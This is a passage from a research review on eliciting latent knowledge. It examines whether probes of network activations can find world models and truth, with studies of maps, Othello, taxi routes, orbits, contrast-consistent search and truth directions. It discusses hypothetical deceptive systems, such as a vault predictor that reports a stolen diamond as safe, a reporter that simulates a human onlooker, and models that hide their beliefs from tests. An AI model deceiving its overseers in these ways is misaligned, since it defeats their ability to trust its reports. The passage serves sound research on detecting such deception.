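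Behaviour has a serious weakness as evidence of belief, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. If the SmartVault chooses a plan that leaves a fake on the pedestal, it may believe that the diamond is safe and care about the diamond, or believe that the diamond is gone and care only about the footage. Wilder accepts that we can rationalise any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and preferences, and therefore thinks we need some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. The vault's owner could also look for other situations in which the two explanations predict different choices, but a system trying to deceive people might avoid revealing itself in any of them.

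This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal marking of truth, but they have practical reasons for requiring one. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but there is no obvious way to pay a language model, and it may not care about being paid. In 2024 they also described the behaviour of language models as quite limited, with no long-term planning. That point has weakened as models have begun to carry out long tasks, which give observers many more choices to interpret. The other part of their argument, that researchers can inspect and change a network's activations far more easily than a person's brain, still holds.

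The two approaches can also support each other. If changing a model's activations alters its reports, plans and predictions together, as a change of belief would, the result is evidence for both. But if the model had no single internal marker of truth and still behaved coherently, the two would disagree. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model lacks a unified representation of truth, while a follower of Dennett would say that it still has beliefs and that a probe was the wrong tool for finding them.

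Wilder also asks who holds the beliefs. They might belong to the trained model, to the model with a particular set of instructions, or to a character it adopts in one conversation. If two characters behave in incompatible ways, we could interpret the system as one agent with inconsistent beliefs or as a simulator of several agents. The same choice arises for the predictor and reporter in ELK. They could be one agent that believes the diamond is gone but says it is safe, or the predictor could believe the diamond is gone while the reporter, as a human simulator, sincerely reports what an onlooker would believe. The owner needs the predictor's answer in either case, so a test of the reporter's sincerity would examine the wrong part of the system.

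## Do trained networks contain models of the world, or only of text?

A direct translator can work only if the network contains something to translate, and a definition of knowledge can't establish whether real networks do. Since about 2022, researchers have looked inside trained networks for a *world model*, an internal structure that represents the entities and relations of some domain and guides the system's outputs. They have mostly studied domains where they already know the right answers, such as geography, board games and the orbits of planets.

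### Reading a map out of a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the locations of places and the dates of events could be predicted from language models' activations. They used existing models, mainly from Meta's Llama-2 family, which is now far behind the best. Their six datasets ranged in size from 19,838 places in New York City to 39,585 places around the world, and one consisted of *New York Times* headlines. They gave the models each name and recorded the activations at its last *token* (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes). They then trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date, from those activations. They trained only the probes, so whatever the probes found must have come from the language models' ordinary pretraining. Williams mistakenly describes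 the experiment as if it had involved training the language models too.

The probes' scores are $R^2$ values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names left out of their training, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City. They scored 0.84 for the death dates of historical figures and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. More flexible probes scored hardly any higher.

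A probe like this could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose the model had one feature for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, but no information about where the countries are. The probe could multiply each feature by its country's average latitude, add up the results, and do the same for longitude. It would then put every place in the middle of the right country, but the countries' locations would have come entirely from the probe's training.

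To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the largest model's error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. Simple country labels can't explain these results, although Gurnee and Tegmark admit that a hierarchy of labels for regions that cross borders might.

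This is good evidence of a structural correspondence. More recently, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a new probe to two of the same datasets and found curved lines and surfaces for time and space in the smallest Llama-2 model. This result describes the shape of the correspondence better, but it still shows only what someone can read from the activations.

Gurnee and Tegmark also held one "time neuron" at various fixed values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases, so some of these activations affect the output. But turning one neuron up or down is like changing the firing of the cricket's bat detector. The intervention doesn't show that the model compares one date or place with another, which *causal sensitivity* to the internal relations would require.

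### Changing the map and watching the output

The best-known intervention experiment involved the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, yet a probe could read from its activations which player held each square. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't simply have been recalling games it had seen.

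There is a strong case that Othello-GPT meets all three conditions for structural representation. Whether a move is legal depends on the line of discs between two squares, so outputs that follow the altered internal board must depend on how the squares relate to each other. If the internal board no longer matches the real one, the model starts to output illegal moves. Altering the internal board is much like moving Paris in the coordinate network, which changed only the answers it should have.

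Language models are harder to test in this way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT2-Medium, a small model from OpenAI, answers the question "What is the capital of Poland?" after seeing an example about France. They converted the activations at each layer into the word that the model would have produced if it had stopped there. At layer 18 the word was "Poland". In layer 19, a component called a feedforward network added a list of numbers $o_{\text{city}}$ to the running activations $\tilde{x}$,

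$$x = \tilde{x} + o_{\text{city}},$$

and the word became "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues then inserted the same numbers into a meaningless context, the words "table mug free China" repeated several times. The model would normally predict "China" next, but with the numbers inserted it favoured "Beijing". Across 248 countries and territories, the intervention raised the correct capital from about the tenth most likely word to about the third, and made it the most likely word in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, compared with about 20% for the capitals of US states. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated some of the less common countries with their capitals.

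This suggests that the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for many countries, which is a structural correspondence of a kind. It is less clear that the model is sensitive to the relation, because adding a fixed list of numbers to "China" requires only one state, not a comparison between two. Williams speculates that the model might work out the difference between its states for France and Paris and then apply that difference to Poland. If so, some relations between states would matter to later processing. An experimenter could test this by altering the difference between France and Paris and checking whether the answer about Poland changed to match. The original experiment also doesn't settle *success relevance*, because it didn't vary how well the internal relations matched the real capitals.

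In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights. They then had the model complete sentences of the form "<city> is located in the country of". Before the model completed each sentence, they changed its activations for the city's name in 80 small steps, moving the probe's reading either closer to the city's true location or further from it.

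Moving the reading away from the truth cut the model's accuracy from about 50% to almost zero, while moving it towards the truth raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance. They may be right, but about half its first answers were wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement if a more accurate map would have helped.

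The collapse is also hard to interpret. Moving the activations eighty steps away from the truth could push them outside their normal range, and many kinds of damage would ruin the answers. Chen and colleagues report the effect of random changes only for a separate classifier they had trained to name the country, where such changes made no difference. They also moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires in that classifier. Argentina and Brazil became more likely and Japan less likely, though not by enough to change the answer. This is better evidence than the collapse, because the probabilities shifted in the direction we would expect if the network used a map.

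The experiment therefore gives some support to success relevance, mostly from the results of making the match worse. It provides little evidence about causal sensitivity to relations, because the model could use a city's coordinates to name its country without comparing the city with any other.

### Taxis in Manhattan

A model can also make excellent predictions when its underlying picture of the world seems badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north, north-west, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated changes in traffic, and a third from random wandering.

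All three models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read the taxi's location from their activations. The first model found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases.

But predicting legal moves can be easy. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four that ends only when the board is full. If the board has seven columns and each holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing whether a model keeps track of the board requires looking at longer sequences of moves.

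Let $q(s)$ be the situation that a sequence of turns $s$ leads to, meaning the taxi's location and its destination. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model treats as possible after $s$. A model that has recovered the street map should satisfy

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \iff L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

The *compression* score measures how well the model treats two routes to the same situation alike. The *distinction* scores measure how well it separates routes that lead to different situations.

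| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe reads the location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two models almost completely failed to recover from detours. The third still completed 74% of its routes when three quarters of the turns were random detours. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

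They found similar gaps elsewhere. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved every fully specified seating puzzle they gave it but scored only 0.21 on compression. An Othello model trained on championship games did poorly on both kinds of score, but one trained on artificial games did well.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, opened up the taxi model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations for each intersection to obtain a characteristic direction, and used these directions to identify the taxi's location. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. To check that the model used the directions, they took cases in which the taxi was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the direction $u_X$ for its actual location and added the direction $u_T$ for another intersection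 next to the same destination:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

In 200 such cases, the model then gave the right turn for the new location 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so 8% of the time with directions for random intersections.

The model also represented the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection and told the model to make a particular turn. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. This matters because it shows that the model's internal states are related in much the same way as the intersections. A turn leads from one state to another as a street leads from one intersection to the next, and the new state then affects which turns the model treats as legal.

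The routes looked so incoherent because the directions representing more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions and therefore overlap. If the signal for the taxi's actual location is weak, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's location. Many of these errors do no harm because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. This describes 0.1% of the situations in training but 5.4% of those in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map.

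If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true location should improve performance, and it did. Routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. A stronger location signal would help little if the model's map were badly garbled, so the improvement is evidence that the map was sound.

Beckmann and colleagues say that the model meets the philosophers' conditions of structural correspondence and exploitation, and I think the evidence largely supports them. A probe can also read latitude and longitude from the intersections' directions with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but the experiments don't show that the model uses these coordinates. The model clearly represents which streets connect which intersections, but it may not represent how far apart the intersections are.

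The original criticism still seems right about the other two models. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained with simulated traffic, though both had a working "compass" that pointed towards the destination. So the best route planner of the three had the poorest internal map, or close to it, while the model with a good map produced routes that looked like nonsense. An observer could not have worked out which model had the good map from how well each one performed.

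The vault owner's predictor could forecast ordinary footage very well without a general model of the room. It could also have an accurate model and still make strange mistakes because it failed to track its position in that model.

### Kepler, Newton and the next position of a planet

Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on simulated orbits would learn Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

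The model predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict gravitational forces. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy for a model that already had the ingredients of Newton's law.

In a larger version of the experiment, researchers searched for the formula that best described the forces the model predicted. The correct formula is Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. For each of four other sets, it returned a different nonsensical formula. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities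 to a simpler predictor, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

They found a milder version of the problem in Othello. When they trained a model to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but even then its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to track only enough of the board to choose a next move. This tendency doesn't rule out a proper map, since the taxi model grouped intersections by their legal turns and could still distinguish nearly all of them.

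Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure with orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. A probe recovered the coordinates from its tokens with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. With distances this unreliable, a model can hardly work out a force that depends on them.

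Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding a little noise to make the models more robust. What the transformers learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it could recover the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

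It is easy to see why. If the positions come at short intervals $\Delta t$, the next one is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the planet's acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions has to work out something like the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and never bother with forces. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions.

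A model that hasn't learned Newton's law may still represent the orbit, for example as an ellipse. But the missing law does show that this representation need not contain the quantities a physicist would ask about. The positive evidence here comes only from probes, so it establishes a correspondence but neither of the conditions for use. The negative evidence is also limited, because further training might fail to use a structure that was already there. The taxi model is another reason not to infer a bad map from bad answers.

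### What a capable agent must contain

The experiments so far concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For every multi-step goal up to some length, such as "go here, then there, then do this twice", the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible.

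Suppose a push opens a certain door 30% of the time. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A perfect agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 29 or lower, and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 30 or higher. By varying $k$ and finding where the choice switches, we learn that the probability is about 30%, even if the agent never reports it. More pushes give a more precise estimate, and a less competent agent gives a rougher one. Repeating this for every action in every state recovers the whole model. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, because its choices between goals of that kind don't reveal the probabilities.

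This result guarantees less than the word "contain" suggests. An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as an agent that planned with a map. We could work out the 30% from the table, but that number would play no part in choosing an action. The theorem therefore doesn't establish either of the conditions for use, or show where to look in a network's activations.

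It also applies only to agents that meet its standard of competence across the whole range of goals. A model trained only to predict text or footage needn't be an agent of this kind. The SmartVault's camera also doesn't show the full state of the room, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed settings. A larger difficulty for ELK is that the method requires the questioner to specify the states that the goals refer to. If an attack involves physics that no human understands, nobody can offer the agent a choice of goals about it.

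### Telling the world apart from what people write about it

Taxi routes and Othello games have an advantage over ordinary text because they reflect the underlying world directly. The streets determine which turns can follow which, so a model that captures the pattern in random routes has captured the map. A language model learns about the world indirectly, through people's writing.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 by imagining a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. The octopus may reply sensibly about coconuts, but it has never come across one and seems to have no way of connecting the word with the object. Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on text was in the same position.

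One reply is that the octopus could represent coconuts through a match between patterns in the messages and patterns in the world. Williams thinks this is possible but that the match isn't enough. As in the earlier example of colours, the match with the world could be a by-product of a match with the statistics of text, and do nothing to explain the model's success.

Williams proposes a test in which an experimenter adjusts the activations so that their relations match the world more closely, and separately so that they match the statistics of text more closely. Whichever change improved the model's performance more would indicate which correspondence the model relies on. Weakening each match should give the same result, with performance falling more when the experimenter weakens the match that the model relies on.

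The test works only for countries where the capital differs from the city most often mentioned with the country. Poland doesn't qualify, since people often mention it with Warsaw, its capital. But people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital, and Lagos is more prominent than Nigeria's capital, Abuja. An experimenter could change the model's internal state for Australia so that its relation to Canberra was more like Poland's relation to Warsaw, and then do the same with Sydney in place of Canberra. If the model relies on a representation of actual capitals somewhere in its processing, there should be a layer where changes toward the capital, made across many countries, help more than changes toward the more prominent city.

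Chen and colleagues did only half of this. They changed how closely the activations matched real locations, but did not separately change how closely the activations matched patterns in how people mention cities and countries. Since nearby cities also tend to appear in similar texts, pushing the activations away from the true coordinates probably weakened both matches. The same applies to the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found. It therefore remains open whether the maps in language models correspond to the world or to patterns in text. The strongest evidence that a network uses a map comes from work on taxis and Othello, where this question barely arises.

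### What counts as success

The test also requires deciding which task to judge the model's performance on. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and nobody retrains the model. Given the prompt "The capital city of Poland is", the model still outputs "Warsaw". This is a failure if its task is to name capitals, but a success if its task is to predict what people would write, since most people would still write "Warsaw".

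Harding stipulates the task and then tests whether an internal state helps the model perform it. This is practical and suits an experimenter who wants to know how a model judges grammar. But two people could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same state if one stipulates "name the capital" and the other stipulates "predict the text".

Williams, following Shea, looks for an answer in the model's history instead. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. Its ancestors kept this habit because those things were usually nutritious, not because they were small and dark. That is a reason to say the frog has failed when it catches a pellet, even though pellets also trigger the snap. For a language model, the corresponding question is what made training strengthen the behaviour.

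In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. A model with only this training therefore has the task of predicting text. Chen and colleagues used only such models, so they should have measured success by how likely an answer was rather than whether it was true. Williams argues that fine-tuning with human feedback is different because raters choose answers partly for being true. A model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers.

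A network's training task doesn't by itself determine what the network represents. A model that only predicts text might still start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to match what a writer who is bad at geography would say. The experiment with Canberra and Sydney would therefore be worth running on both kinds of model, with a different measure of success for each.

If a model's ability to refer to things in the world depends on its training history, two identical models can differ in whether they refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises this objection against philosophers who hold that only models trained with feedback can refer. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that the feedback leaves its weights unchanged. On their view, the model could refer to things after this training, but an exact copy made beforehand could not. Søgaard thinks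 this is absurd, particularly given how often people copy models.

The objection also applies to Williams's account of tasks. One could accept the consequence, like those who think an organ's function depends on how it evolved. But it would be odd for the vault's owner to care about the difference. The two copies would give the same forecasts and respond the same way to every intervention, so an honest reporter for one would also be honest for the other. It is better to treat their history as evidence about which structures they are likely to have.

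Feedback is weaker evidence than Williams suggests, because raters reward answers that they believe to be true. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, a rater who hadn't heard the news would mark "Warsaw" as correct and "Kraków" as a mistake. Feedback is therefore no better at picking out a model that tracks capitals, rather than raters' beliefs about them, than it is at picking out a direct translator.

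## Can internal evidence separate what is true from what people would say?

Suppose the SmartVault has a night guard who calls the police when the diamond seems to be missing. To forecast these calls as well as the camera footage, the predictor must track both where the diamond is and where the guard thinks it is. Its model of the guard's beliefs can be as good a structural representation as its model of the actual room. The parts of the belief model match the room as the guard imagines it, later processing uses the model to forecast the calls, and the forecasts get worse if it stops matching the guard's beliefs.

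A structural account of knowledge therefore rules out mere correlations, but both pictures satisfy it. It can identify what each picture represents, because they explain success at different forecasts, but it doesn't determine which one a reporter uses. If the guard is right about the diamond in every training case, a reporter could use either picture and give the same answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same choice between honest answers and answers that people would judge to be true, using diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to its picture of the world.

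One reply is that the two pictures play different causal roles. The guard's beliefs depend on what the guard sees, which depends on the room. If an experimenter moved the diamond in the first picture, the forecast footage and the guard's forecast beliefs should both change. If the experimenter changed only the guard's beliefs, the forecast calls should change but the diamond should stay where it was. These interventions would distinguish the pictures even if nobody knew where the real diamond was.

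This is a good reply in principle, but it assumes that the experimenter has found both pictures and that the network represents them separately. The experiments by Steele and colleagues suggest that networks may not separate them, since believed and real colours shared a "slot". Christiano and colleagues also point out that the predictor needn't contain a picture of anyone's beliefs, because the reporter can learn to model a person by itself.

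Most researchers have instead looked for some property that truth has and that other features of a network lack.

### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few features of a language model other than truth to obey this rule, so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) they used it to search for truth without labels, a method they call contrast-consistent search (CCS).

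For each yes-or-no question $q$, they write one version that ends in "Yes", $x^+$, and one that ends in "No", $x^-$, and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from the first set and the average "No" activations from the second, to stop a probe from simply reading which word came last. They then train a probe $p$, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

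$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. For example, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The loss can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

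Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any overall bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same prompts, slightly more than before. This is the most important result for ELK because CCS stayed accurate while the model's answers got worse, but it comes from one model.

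The method doesn't reveal which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, so its score could never fall below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are.

### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special advantage under this loss. Let $h(q)$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains the letter K. Take the probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

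$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = (h-h)^2 = 0,$$

$$\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is just $h(q)$.

The proof does not show whether a real network's activations contain what such a probe needs. If a network recorded only whether the question had a K, it would record the same thing for both versions, but the probe has to give them opposite outputs. The probe needs a state that combines the feature with the answer, such as "has a K and ends in Yes, or has no K and ends in No". Truth naturally has this form, and one might hope that few other properties do.

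Experiments on this question have been discouraging. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting values had not.

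In a more realistic version, each prompt reported the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This doesn't show that they had found a representation of Alice's mind because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the sentiment word in "Alice thinks it is positive" matched the word at the end of the prompt. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made a matching answer a reasonable prediction for the model.

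In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt did not state Alice's opinion about that text. Instead, it included worked examples in which she answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. This is better evidence that a search for consistency can find a character's view, because the probes had no stated opinion to match. However, two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly gave the correct topic.

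One of those methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. Its results usually matched those of CCS. The negation rule may therefore have contributed little even when CCS succeeded, and both methods may simply find the most prominent feature.

Later methods have had the same trouble. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search begins, which should help with random words. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that prominent features still mislead both methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy cases. In a test of whether political statements were factually correct, every method except a combination of several PCA probes followed the statements' political leaning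 more closely than their accuracy. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did no better than chance at identifying a preference for poems that mention the sun. This failure is less worrying than the political one because the test was meant to be impossible, as the model had no way to know of the preference.

### Could stricter consistency rules work?

CCS uses only one rule that truth obeys, which concerns negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding the other laws of probability would not isolate truth either, because other properties also satisfy them. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1.

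That is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because CCS compares a claim with its negation. If a claim is true but unpopular, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would output about 0 for the claim, because few people believe it, and about 0 for the negation, because it is false. The two outputs would add up to about 0 instead of 1, so the loss would be high.

Stricter rules can also exclude some facts about what people believe. Suppose Ann believes both A and B, Ben believes only A, and Cat believes only B. Most believe A and most believe B, but only Ann believes "A and B". A probe for what most people believe would therefore break the rules for conjunctions.

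However, consistency can't exclude the beliefs of one sufficiently consistent person. ARC's human simulator, for example, takes its answers from a Bayes net, which obeys all the rules of probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist because powerful models will be able to simulate other agents' beliefs, which will have much the same consistency as knowledge.

In 2022 Burns suggested that there might be only a few such features, so people could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, would help a model predict internet text. If only two candidates remained, the vault's owner could reject any plan on which they disagreed about the diamond. With hundreds of candidates, the owner would probably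 have to reject almost every plan.

The owner could also look for the candidate that the model acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's actions carry information about the truth beyond the probabilities it states, using the condition on beliefs and actions that Wilder describes. One could apply the same test to a candidate found by a probe. If the candidate were the guard's opinion but the model acted on the diamond's real position, the model's actions would still correlate with that position after controlling for the guard's opinion. But the test works only where the experimenter already knows the true state.

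Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, finds that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, helps predict its responses to new prompts. This makes it more plausible that there is one belief to look for. However, a single degree of belief could predict responses just as well for a model that always told people what they expected to hear.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

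If consistency can't pick out truth, training on labeled statements might. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model from Meta, using statements labeled true or false about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer, when tested on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training.

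The researchers then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%. A score this far below chance suggests the probes were detecting a real but misleading pattern. For example, a probe that detected whether the earth, orbiting and the sun go together would label both sentences true. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

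They also tried CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for ordinary statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, despite the subtraction that was supposed to prevent this.

Negation may be a fairly superficial problem. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that accounts for the difference between affirmative and negated statements and separates simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got negated statements almost perfectly backwards,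 but by the middle layers they handled both plain and negated statements well. The early layers seem to mix up truth with whether the sentence contains a "not", and later processing separates them. This can't fully explain the older failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of a 60-layer model.

Other limits look harder to fix. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57. The information was therefore readable, but along a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed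 the best direction for simple facts almost completely. But with such instructions, probes trained on single sums transferred perfectly to simple facts about cities.

The largest model in that study had nine billion parameters, and more capable models may be more uniform. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it tested. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and on question-answer pairs. This is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that its probes may not measure truth, and it didn't test whether the models use the directions. A probe that detected whether careful reference books would accept a statement could transfer just as well.

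### Directions that turn round during a conversation

Context can also change what a direction means. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that irrelevant passages moved a statement considerably along the truth direction. More promisingly, it also reports that moving a premise along the direction partly determined where related conclusions fell, as we would expect if the model used its judgement of the premise to judge the conclusions.

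*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer contexts, mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions, each answered both ways, and trained a probe to tell the factual answer from the other one. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some deliberately wrong answers, the probe's readings reversed.

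Perhaps the probe had only learned which answer the conversation called for. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it had to follow the facts in both. They measured how well it separated the answers by

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's reading, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe has them the wrong way round overall.

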